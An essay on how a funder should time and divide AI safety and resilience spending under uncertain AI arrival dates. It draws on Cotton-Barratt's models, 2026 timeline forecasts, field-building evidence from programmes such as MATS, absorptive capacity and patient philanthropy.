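People who work on a problem today also publish results, train students and persuade others to join them. Cotton-Barratt's other model takes the opposite extreme and assumes that total work on each problem grows exponentially, with growth depending entirely on work already done. If a funder raises the total by 1% today, it stays 1% higher until AI arrives than it would otherwise have been.

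Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 researcher-years or 100,000. The later problem's larger eventual total therefore no longer counts against it. What matters is how large a share of the existing work one more unit represents, so the formula becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at a late arrival is now about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at an early one.

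The two models give different results because only one of them assumes that work attracts more work. If other work is fixed, a researcher-year done in 2015 for a 2060 arrival adds very little to decades of later effort. If it instead attracts more work, its contribution grows along with the field until 2060. With the median inputs, and if work aimed at an early arrival attracts no further work, each unit aimed at a late arrival has to lead to 3.3 units in total, counting itself, for the two to be equally valuable.

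Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between his models. He concluded that research aimed at a late arrival is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, which fits Toby Ord's argument that early effort should go into setting a field's direction and helping it grow. He also noted that unlimited exponential growth was probably unrealistic and made research aimed at a late arrival look better than it should.

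### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs rest on very little evidence. Five people at the same institute supplied most of the estimates, without discussing them. Combining the lowest figures for every term in the fixed-effort model gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Probably nobody held either set of views, but Cotton-Barratt found that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

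Taking a single best guess for resources also exaggerates the case for early work. As Cotton-Barratt pointed out, a funder should average 1/r over the possibilities, not r. Suppose a late arrival is equally likely to bring 2 or 18 times as much total work as an early one. The average of r is 10, but the average of 1/r is the same as if r were certain to be 3.6. Using 3.6 instead of 10 lowers the ratio from 3.3 to about 1.2. An extra unit of work would matter a great deal in a late world where the field has shrunk, and such worlds pull up the average of 1/r.

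The assumption of logarithmic returns matters at least as much. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them at once. Doubling their total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units lowers the value of a marginal unit by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. If returns fell that slowly over a tenfold increase in effort, the early bet's advantage in the fixed-effort model would shrink from 3.3 to almost exactly 1. With 200 problems, the same doubling lowers the marginal value by a factor of 1.9, and the advantage would be about 2.8. Cotton-Barratt doubted that the 100-problem field was realistic, since work on a subject usually raises new questions faster than it answers old ones.

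Returns can also be worse than logarithmic if AI arrives early. Suppose alignment certainly requires 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, as well as an insight of unknown difficulty. If AI arrives after only 300 researcher-years of work, one more researcher-year achieves nothing. A neglected problem is worth funding only if researchers have some chance of finishing, or if a partial solution helps. Partial solutions probably help in alignment, because a test that catches some dangerous behaviour is better than no test.

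### Arrival forecasts in 2026

Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, and some forecasters now expect transformative AI well before then. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, published its latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, a company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The team put the chance of AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

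The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

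An independent survey gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction.

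| Forecast | Milestone | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI that fully automates coding at an AI company | 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, 90% by 2085 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065, if it arrives before 2100 |

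The milestones differ, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The panel answered before METR's report appeared, and its members have tended to expect too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. That makes 2050 look late, though a forecaster who is wrong about the next 18 months may still be right about an obstacle ten years away.

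There are also reasons to doubt the 2027 forecast. Tadepalli (2026) pointed out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR had measured progress towards automating AI research. People with longer timelines usually disagree about a separate question, whether automated researchers could then quickly build AI that outperforms experts in every other field. Tadepalli also thought that extra computing power for experiments probably explained about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as help from AI did. Anthropic staff had reported in informal polls that AI sped up their work by as much as 12 times, but he calculated that OpenAI researchers' answers to a different question implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

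Individual forecasts have also changed a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the November update, had a median date for AGI of about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In December 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mostly because Kokotajlo and his colleagues had changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then brought his own median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A funder that rebuilt its whole portfolio after each of these changes would have finished very little research.

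Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He rejected any plan that needs time beyond 2027, and any plan that depends on a 2027 arrival and has no fallback. This seems right for a funder, and it agrees with Cotton-Barratt's suggestion to run separate efforts for early and late arrivals instead of looking for one strategy that suits both.

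### The models with newer dates

The panel's forecasts fit Cotton-Barratt's formula well if the boundary between soon and later moves to the end of 2039. They imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by then and a 60% chance between 2040 and 2100, a ratio of 0.33. With his other median inputs, the fixed-effort model gives a ratio of 5 in favour of the early period, while the growth model gives 1 (0.33 × 3), which favours neither period. Even forecasters with a median of 2050 therefore have reason to support some research aimed at AGI arriving in the 2030s.

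Someone who shares the November forecast can usefully divide early from late arrival at the end of 2027. A 35–65% chance of arrival before then puts the odds of early versus late arrival between 0.5 and 1.9. Far more resources might be available if arrival is late. In Chuzeville's funding scenario, strict AI safety funding from 2027 to 2035 totals more than 130 times the amount for 2027 alone. That ratio is far above the highest of the 2015 estimates, but it overstates the difference in work because funders would be competing for many of the same researchers.

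With an arrival this close, however, lead times matter too. Cotton-Barratt could ignore them because his early period lasted 20 years. If AI that outperforms top experts arrives in December 2027, work funded that January has to take effect within eleven months, so betting on 2027 means funding extra tests, computing power and salaries for experienced researchers.

### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

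In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note Forethought published in January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill respond to the common argument for concentrating on early arrivals. They define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given arrival scenario comes true. Leverage corresponds to everything in Cotton-Barratt's formula except the probabilities, so a funder has to multiply it by the probability of each scenario.

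In their scenarios, AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They agree that an early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. But a later arrival gives people who care about the problem more time to build money, skills and understanding. They say the effective altruism community, which provides much of the field's funding, has grown by 10–25% a year.

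They also took into account, as the 2015 models did not, that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world would go well afterwards. Each author estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, leaving enough people with good values in charge, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. Multiplying these four probabilities gives a rough score for the value of a future without a takeover.

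| Author | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

In the 2027 scenario, the main problem is that a small group might seize power during a fast takeoff, while in the 2045 scenario it is that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would probably have more influence. Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 by Mia Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do more good by working on the 2027 scenario only if they could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

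The scores could easily change. Mia Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, and using that figure would reduce 2035's advantage over 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75. This correction matters much less than the authors' warning that they might have ranked 2027 highest if they had made their estimates on another day. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues disagreed about resources by a factor of more than 20, so a 30–50% correction for the value of the future is unlikely to settle the choice.

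Forethought's advice depends on what kind of resource a person has. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should concentrate on arrivals nearer 2027, because capable people would then be scarce. Funders should concentrate on arrivals closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in two years and a slower takeoff might let them hire large numbers of AI researchers. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should concentrate on arrivals around 2045, when a takeover is less likely to undo their work.

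This advice applies less well to the funder with $100 million than to the OpenAI Foundation. The smaller funder doesn't need projects that can absorb tens of billions, and might well spend its whole budget on experienced people who could use more staff or computing power. Its money would then be closer to direct work, and the argument for aiming at 2027 would apply to it too.

### Relevance and the choice between alignment and resilience

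Alignment work on today's models may not carry over to later ones, whereas measures to protect food supplies or clean indoor air depend less on how AI is built. If so, Cotton-Barratt's relevance term implies that a funder who expects a late arrival should favour resilience. This is an inference from the formula, and neither Cotton-Barratt nor Forethought makes the comparison.

According to Forethought, superintelligence would be especially likely to come from current methods if it arrived soon, but by 2035 companies might have reached the limits of those methods and moved on. Today's models first learn from huge amounts of human writing, which gives them a good grasp of what people value and may make them easier to train. Mia Taylor and MacAskill contrast them with a system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. A technique that explains a principle to a model in English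 would be of little use on such a system.

But alignment methods sometimes still work after the technology changes. OpenAI trained its language models using people's judgements, a method first applied to video games and simulated robots. Researchers' skills can also remain useful after their findings become obsolete. Forethought points out that work aimed at an early arrival builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI comes later.

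Resilience measures can also go out of date. A respirator bought in 2027 will have expired long before 2045. Software defences age even faster, because both the software and the attackers change. Knowledge about the physical world lasts much longer. If researchers find out which crops grow in dim, cold conditions, or how much ultraviolet light is safe in a classroom, the answers should still hold in 2045.

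The value of today's alignment work depends only modestly on whether it stays relevant if AI arrives late. Under the 2015 medians for probability and resources, an early arrival has an 18% chance and a late one an 82% chance, with ten times as much total work done in the late case as in the early one. Assuming logarithmic returns and fixed effort, an alignment project that is fully relevant in both cases gets only 31% of its value from the late one. If it were only 30% as relevant there, it would lose about a fifth of its total value. A higher chance of an early arrival would make the loss smaller. The risk that today's alignment work will become obsolete is therefore a fairly weak reason not to fund it.

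The late case could matter much more for emergency food research, because the field may stay small. If the total work done before a late arrival were only twice that done before an early one, a study equally relevant to both would get about 70% of its value from the late arrival. Lasting relevance is a real advantage for this research, unless governments take it up on a large scale in the meantime.

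Logarithmic returns are a poor guide for stockpiles. Cotton-Barratt derived them for problems of unknown difficulty, which he contrasted with known tasks that people repeat many times, such as giving a laptop to every child. Buying respirators is one of these repeated tasks. Each respirator does roughly as much good as the last until every essential worker has one, and any more do very little. Buying for an early arrival is therefore no more valuable just because others will have done less by then, unless they would have bought enough for everyone by a late arrival. The best date for buying a stockpile therefore depends mainly on its lead time and shelf life.

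Mia Taylor and MacAskill's estimates also give some support to spending on resilience in late-arrival scenarios. Leaving aside takeovers and extreme concentration of power, Mia Taylor put the chance of another catastrophe that ruins the long-term future at 3% in the 2027 scenario and 5% in the 2045 one, while MacAskill put it at 1.5% and 4.5%. A longer wait means more years in which people could use AI to make a biological weapon or great powers could go to war. Both were guessing, and they counted only damage to the distant future, so a pandemic that killed millions without affecting the long-term future would barely change their estimates. A funder who also cares about those deaths has a stronger reason to pay for resilience, whichever scenario they expect.

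## Field-building and the capacity to use money later

Field-building grants change what later grants can buy. A training programme adds researchers whom other funders can employ, and a new institute gives those funders somewhere to send money. Field-building is most valuable under Cotton-Barratt's growth model, in which work attracts more work.

### Ord's five considerations

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) when an hour of work does the most to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. His reasoning applies equally to the money that pays for that work.

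His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about the form it will take. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may later find that another danger mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

Course setting, or finding a better direction for a large effort, is more useful early. If a community is training specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists, each year it delays the change it trains another group of people in the wrong skills.

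Self-improvement is also more useful early. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because the graduate has longer to use it. Ord applied this to organisations too, and counted as self-improvement anything that makes an organisation or movement less likely to collapse.

The potential for growth is the strongest reason to build a movement early. People who join a cause can recruit others, so Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected growth to level off once the movement had reached the people easiest to interest. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

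Ord uses "serial depth" to describe work that people have to do in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. Research with many dependent steps therefore has to start early, but Ord was least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and do more of the research on specific risks after that. He thought specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. He still wanted some early research, to find out which risks were credible, to win academic respect and to give the movement something to organise around. One reader agreed with the last reason, replying that doing interesting research attracts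 researchers rather than the people who like to talk, who are drawn by talk about research.

This ordering depends on how much time is left. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. If only two or three years remain, most of the ordering reverses. Nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait, because researchers can already study systems similar to those that may prove dangerous. New recruits have little time to recruit anyone else, and a student who starts a degree may not finish it in time. Serial depth becomes a reason to start immediately on research whose steps must be done in order. Only quick course setting, such as moving an existing team to a better problem, keeps most of its value.

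### One researcher today or one in four years

Suppose a field grows by 25% a year, and a grant recruits and trains one researcher, whom other funders then employ until transformative AI arrives in ten years. How much value the grant loses if it is made four years later depends on why the field is growing.

If the field grows 25% a year, the long-run effect of a grant that adds one researcher depends on what causes the growth. If all of it comes from people in the field bringing in others, the grant has added 1.25^n people after n years. If people in the field cause only a fifth of the growth, it has added 1.05^n. If they cause none of it, because newcomers join after reading about AI in the news, the grant adds one person no matter when the funder makes it.

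| Growth caused by people in the field | People after ten years: grant today | People after ten years: grant in 4 years | Researcher-years by then: grant today | Researcher-years by then: grant in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (25% a year) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 33 | 11 |
| One-fifth (5% a year) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 13 | 7 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 |

In the top row, the field would have 2.4 times as many people without the four-year wait, so the funder's money would have to grow by 25% a year to make up for waiting. In the middle row, 5% a year would be enough. In the bottom row, the field loses only four years of one person's work, which somebody would have had to pay for. So the funder should compare its investment return with the growth that people in the field cause, which may be far below the observed growth.

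Compounding also takes time. Over ten years, full recruitment adds 23 researcher-years to the 10 the first researcher would have contributed alone. Over five years, it adds only about 3 to the first researcher's 5.

### How soon field-building pays back

The money could instead pay an experienced researcher to work for a year. Training new people does more good only if transformative AI arrives later than

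T* = s + 1 / (n × a × q)

Here s is the number of years before the new people start useful work, and n is how many of them the funder can train for the price of one experienced researcher-year. a is the share of them who add to the field, which excludes those who would have entered it anyway and those who take a job that an equally good person would have filled. q is their yearly output relative to the experienced researcher's. Once they start work, they produce the equivalent of n × a × q experienced researcher-years each year, so they take 1/(n × a × q) years to match the one researcher-year the funder could have bought instead.

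The payback times below assume hypothetical values of four trainees (n = 4), each half as productive as the experienced researcher (q = 0.5).

| Share who add to the field | Useful work starts after 1 year | Useful work starts after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 3 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 7 years |

On these numbers, a funder who is confident that AI will arrive in less than two years should always pay the experienced researcher. A funder who thinks it equally likely to arrive at any time between 2 and 8 years from now can expect each trainee who starts work after one year to have four years to work before AI arrives. Training is then the better choice if more than 12.5% of trainees add to the field. That threshold should be somewhat higher, because the calculation ignores the extra value of research before an early arrival, when fewer other people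 will have worked on the problem.

The formula also leaves out the trainees' later salaries. Leaving them out is reasonable if other funders have money and can't find people to spend it on. But if the salaries come out of money that would have paid other researchers, training mostly replaces one group of researchers with another.

Evidence on s comes mainly from selective programmes. A grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) and said in its discussion that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. She made an exception for programmes aimed at high-school pupils, which depend more on advanced AI arriving late.

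MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, runs for 12 weeks. In a 2024 follow-up of fellows who stayed for its extension phase, MATS found 61% working full-time on AI safety within five months. Its director, Ryan Kidd, said in a reply to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) that the results he values most, such as new organisations and field-defining research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. One year is therefore a fair value of s for getting people into jobs, and two years is safer for their main achievements. People MATS would have rejected probably take longer.

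AI progress may shorten the time in which newcomers are useful. One participant in the capacity-building discussion guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with AI systems at research. If so, the useful share of trainees would halve. With s at one year, a programme whose share would otherwise be 25% would take five years to break even instead of three. Others replied that AI tools help newcomers learn faster, and that much of the field's good comes from policy work and public explanation. The guess applies less to those jobs.

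### How fast the field has grown

By one count, the number of full-time equivalent staff working on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025, or roughly 40% a year. Technical staff doubled to about 600, while staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to about 500. The number of technical organisations has grown by about 24% a year since 2010. The staff count covers organisations that work on AI safety, so it misses many university researchers.

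The number of AI safety papers has grown faster. Another group used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, based on titles and abstracts. It classified 101 papers as AI safety in 2023, or 1.5% of the total. In 2026 the count was 999, or 8.3% of the papers accepted so far, with one conference still to come.

Most of these papers came from outside the organisations that safety funders support. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. By 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the group could obtain had such a link, or about 16%. This low share suggests using roughly the middle row of the compounding table instead of the top one. The share is a loose guide, since a university team may owe its topic to earlier work that a safety funder supported, and some funded teams would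 have written their papers anyway.

### Growth that a grant caused

Training programmes report good results for their alumni. MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years and reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded organisations. In its late 2025 alumni survey, 83% to 100% of respondents from each recent cohort worked at AI safety organisations. MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to respond and recommended treating the results as an upper bound.

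None of this shows what the same people would have done without the programme. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison group and only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. Most of these programmes could form a comparison group from rejected applicants, because they turn away far more people than they accept and keep the scores and contact details of those they reject.

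Thomas-Walters argued that a job placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have entered the field anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. If each condition holds half the time, and the two are independent, only a quarter of placements make the field larger. She noted that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to enter the field.

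The benefits alumni report fit her concern. In MATS's survey, 32 respondents said the programme improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it strengthened their CVs, and 24 said it gave them professional connections. Better skills increase what the field can do, whereas a stronger CV may only help one applicant get a job ahead of another. It can also save employers time when hiring.

The evidence about programmes other than MATS has a similar weakness. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 60% listed a programme or organisation that its team had funded among the four main influences on their careers. The programmes very likely had some effect, but the survey left out people who attended them and then did something else.

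Some individual effects look large. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that Apollo would not exist without MATS. In other cases, field-building only speeds up what would have happened anyway. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker, thought that being around people at Oxford who already cared about AI safety had led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. A funder should count that as half a year of extra work, not a whole career. In an earlier survey, 10% of MATS alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

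Kidd told Thomas-Walters that MATS exists mainly to bring talented people into the field faster, and that it doesn't aim to recruit only people who would otherwise never have joined. Speeding up their entry matters most if AI arrives soon. A six-month head start is a sixth of the working time left if AI arrives in three years, but only a fortieth if it arrives in twenty.

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed, 18 months after the decision. Selectors can't reliably tell such people apart, so a difference between the groups would probably come from the programme. Most cohorts are too small to show a difference, so programmes would have to pool their records. A member of the training group ML4Good objected that three people in a cohort of 15 often do more good than the other 12, and that these three are well above the cut-off.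 Thomas-Walters had answered a similar point earlier, saying that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Her study would cost little and disrupt nobody, so a funder with $100 million could reasonably make it a condition of a large training grant.

Field-building can also do harm by supplying people to the companies racing to build AI. Participants in the capacity-building discussion disagreed about whether early efforts to spread concern about AI were partly to blame for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One wrote that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those working on AI capabilities by eight to one. That ratio is reassuring if people in the two groups have similar influence, but one founder of a successful AI company could have more influence than many safety researchers combined.

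### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is the rate at which a field can turn money into good work. When funding exceeds that rate, organisations hire people they can't supervise, or grantmakers leave the money unspent.

Too few experienced people can supervise newcomers. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 2025 count of everyone in the field. If the field kept growing at 40% a year, it would add only about 440 jobs. Both figures are rough, and some people complete more than one fellowship, but many graduates will probably not find a job in AI safety.

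MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations with money still couldn't take on many juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few well. Interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Żurek also found shortages of experienced operations staff. One good head of operations may let an organisation hire several researchers, so paying for that post could add more research than another fellowship would.

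A shortage of grantmakers may also limit spending. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without the hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

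His figure is close to the current average. One commenter put the number of full-time AI safety grantmakers at about 50, and $1.6 billion a year divided among 50 people is $32 million each. But if the money would otherwise go out a year later, the grantmaker adds only the value of granting it sooner. If a year's delay lowers the value of a grant by a fifth, bringing $30 million forward is worth about $6 million, which is still a lot for one person's work.

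The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the shortage was real. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits people for a month or two to make similar decisions. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can have room for more money and still fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, want a different funder, or be waiting for someone to review it. He also said that his team now spends much of its time identifying what new organisations are needed and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than answering applications.

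Marcus Abramovitch calculated that the field had only about 28 workers for each grantmaker, and many of those workers were at companies that need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that it was better to count the people who could work in the field if they had funding. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and thought a surplus of money might mean that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. With so few workers per grantmaker, approving renewals probably can't take up all of 50 grantmakers' time, but the field may still need more people to create new organisations.

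Funders can also help the field absorb more money by changing their own procedures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It still describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. The growth in commitments suggests that the field can accept much more money, but it will take years to learn whether the additional work is as good as what was funded before.

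### Giving before the Anthropic donors

In December 2025, a donor who usually gives away half of his income argued for front-loading donations. He was considering drawing on his savings to give before Anthropic's employees could sell their shares. In his example, other people give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now instead of splitting it evenly between the two years, the second $100,000 raises this year's funding by 9%, whereas it would have raised next year's by only 1%. He had also learned from running a project to detect new pathogens that a programme takes time to grow.

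A common reply is that the money may not come. Anthropic's value may fall, and many people who promise large gifts never make them. One sceptic offered an even bet that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give less than $1 billion before June 2027. Charity founders in other causes said they had seen no sign of new donors.

This reply has to be very strong to change the donor's decision. If returns are logarithmic in each year, and other people would give $1 million again next year without the new money, giving everything now is better as long as the chance of the $10 million is above about 10%. If the new donors would only double the charity's funding, the threshold rises to about 18%.

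But the calculation leaves out what happens when an organisation expands and then has to shrink. Staff who left secure jobs would lose their new ones, as people did when the FTX Future Fund collapsed. A donor can reduce this risk by paying for things that don't create lasting salary bills, or by promising several years of support to fewer organisations.

Coefficient Giving also argues for spending soon. It expects more philanthropic money, and it says organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. For example, if an organisation can double its useful spending each year, an extra $1 million in 2026 lets it use an extra $4 million in 2028. That added capacity is valuable only if donors provide the money to use it.

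Others add that late funding can't buy credibility, because policymakers and journalists take years to trust an organisation. Very large new funders will also choose mostly among existing organisations at first, and an evaluator that has to be independent of AI companies needs early donors with no ties to them. Coefficient Giving's recent grants partly support this view. Redwood Research, which tests ways of controlling untrustworthy AI, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, each received about $70 million after several years of published work. But Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the established researcher Geoffrey Irving. A funder can therefore gain credibility quickly by backing people who already have it, but the number of such people is limited.

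Critics of the call to prepare for new money say it gets the order wrong, because founders can't build an organisation until somebody pays for it. Most groups also start small, and a new lobbying organisation may be unable to use millions well in its first two years. This is a good objection to telling founders to get ready without funding them. It also gives a donor who has money now a reason to give early. If an organisation needs two years at a small scale before it can grow, it has to start two years before the large donors arrive.

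### Building capacity for resilience

Absorptive capacity also limits resilience spending. A government that decides to spend $1 billion on respirators in an emergency can buy only what factories can make.

Consider a production line that takes 12 months to build and can then make 10 million respirators a month. With 18 months of warning, a funder who starts building at the warning gets six months of production, or 60 million respirators. If the line already exists and stands idle, the same warning gives 18 months of production, or 180 million. In general, having the line in advance multiplies what later money can buy by

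W / (W − b)

where W is the warning time and b is the time needed to build the line. The multiplier here is 3. With 13 months of warning it would be 13, and with 12 months or less, later money could buy nothing from a new line in time.

This multiplication differs from the growth of a research field because an idle line doesn't lead anyone to build another, so its effect never compounds. Each new line adds as much as the first until there are enough respirators, and after that more lines are useless. The owner also has to maintain the equipment and replace perishable materials. If upkeep costs 10% of the construction price each year, ten years of waiting doubles the total cost.

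Trained staff come closer to Ord's idea of growth, because a nurse who has learned infection control can teach colleagues. Training can spread quickly through a hospital this way, but it stops spreading once everyone has had it, and people forget procedures they never use.

A standing contract, in which a manufacturer promises to supply a buyer in an emergency, protects no more people in total if it only reserves part of what the factory would have made anyway. It just moves one buyer ahead of another. A fellowship has the same problem if it only helps one applicant take a job from another. A funder should pay for contracts that oblige the manufacturer to keep spare capacity, and should periodically test whether that capacity works.

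Some resilience spending is ordinary field-building, because people have to design the air filters and run the monitoring networks. Coefficient Giving granted $30 million for biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. These totals don't separate spending on production capacity from spending on research and training, so we can't use them to estimate how much more an emergency budget could now buy.

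Nearsightedness is a weak reason to delay building respirator production capacity, because respirators are useful however AI is built. If transformative AI is near, that also weakens the case for this capacity less than the case for training researchers. A training programme may take three to six years to repay its cost, whereas a production line is useful as soon as it is finished and costs less to maintain if the wait is short. A funder who expects transformative AI in about three years therefore has a better case for building spare production capacity than for starting a broad training programme, provided that construction takes about a year and the supply of respirators is still far below what essential workers would need.

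## Saving and investing when the deadline is unknown

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money for a long time to give more later. The economist Philip Trammell, its best-known advocate, has mostly considered funds that might last for centuries, whereas a funder worried about AI may have only a few years. But the formula economists use to set spending from a fund can include a yearly chance that the money stops being useful, so a funder who doesn't know the deadline can use it as a starting point.

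### The case for patience

Trammell argues that patient donors can benefit from other people's impatience. In a podcast by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…*, he imagined that a dollar invested today becomes $1.06 next year, while the cost of making someone better off rises by 4% because people are getting richer. The other two percentage points compensate impatient people for waiting. A donor who cares equally about people this year and next year can therefore do about 2% more good by waiting a year. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concluded that under standard assumptions such donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

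Waiting looks even better if impatient donors fund the same cause, because a patient donor will think the impatient ones are already spending too much too early. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) found that in the simplest cases impatient funders pay for everything at first and patient funders pay for everything later. A patient funder with a small share of the money gains most from waiting. But in the discussion of *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current problems*, he estimated that the wait would be about 50 years if a patient funder shares a narrow cause with one impatient funder of the same size. For raising human consumption in general, he suggested something like a thousand years.

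The simplest evidence for waiting comes from global poverty. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares a 5.2% long-run return on shares, after inflation, with income growth of 2.62% among the world's poorest people. The essay says there is no such simple comparison for existential risk, because nobody knows how the cost of reducing it changes over time.

Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) covers a broader set of causes. It compares giving $1 million now with investing it for ten years, and multiplies three factors much like G, P and M in the earlier formula. For a donor who wants to improve the long-term future, it estimates that investing does nine times as much good on average, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times, and has a 70% chance of doing more good than giving now.

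Most of that average comes from what donors are expected to learn. Many of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed saw a real chance that, within ten years, donors would learn enough to find opportunities more than ten times as good. The average was only 2.1 times for helping people alive today, where researchers had already compared many programmes.

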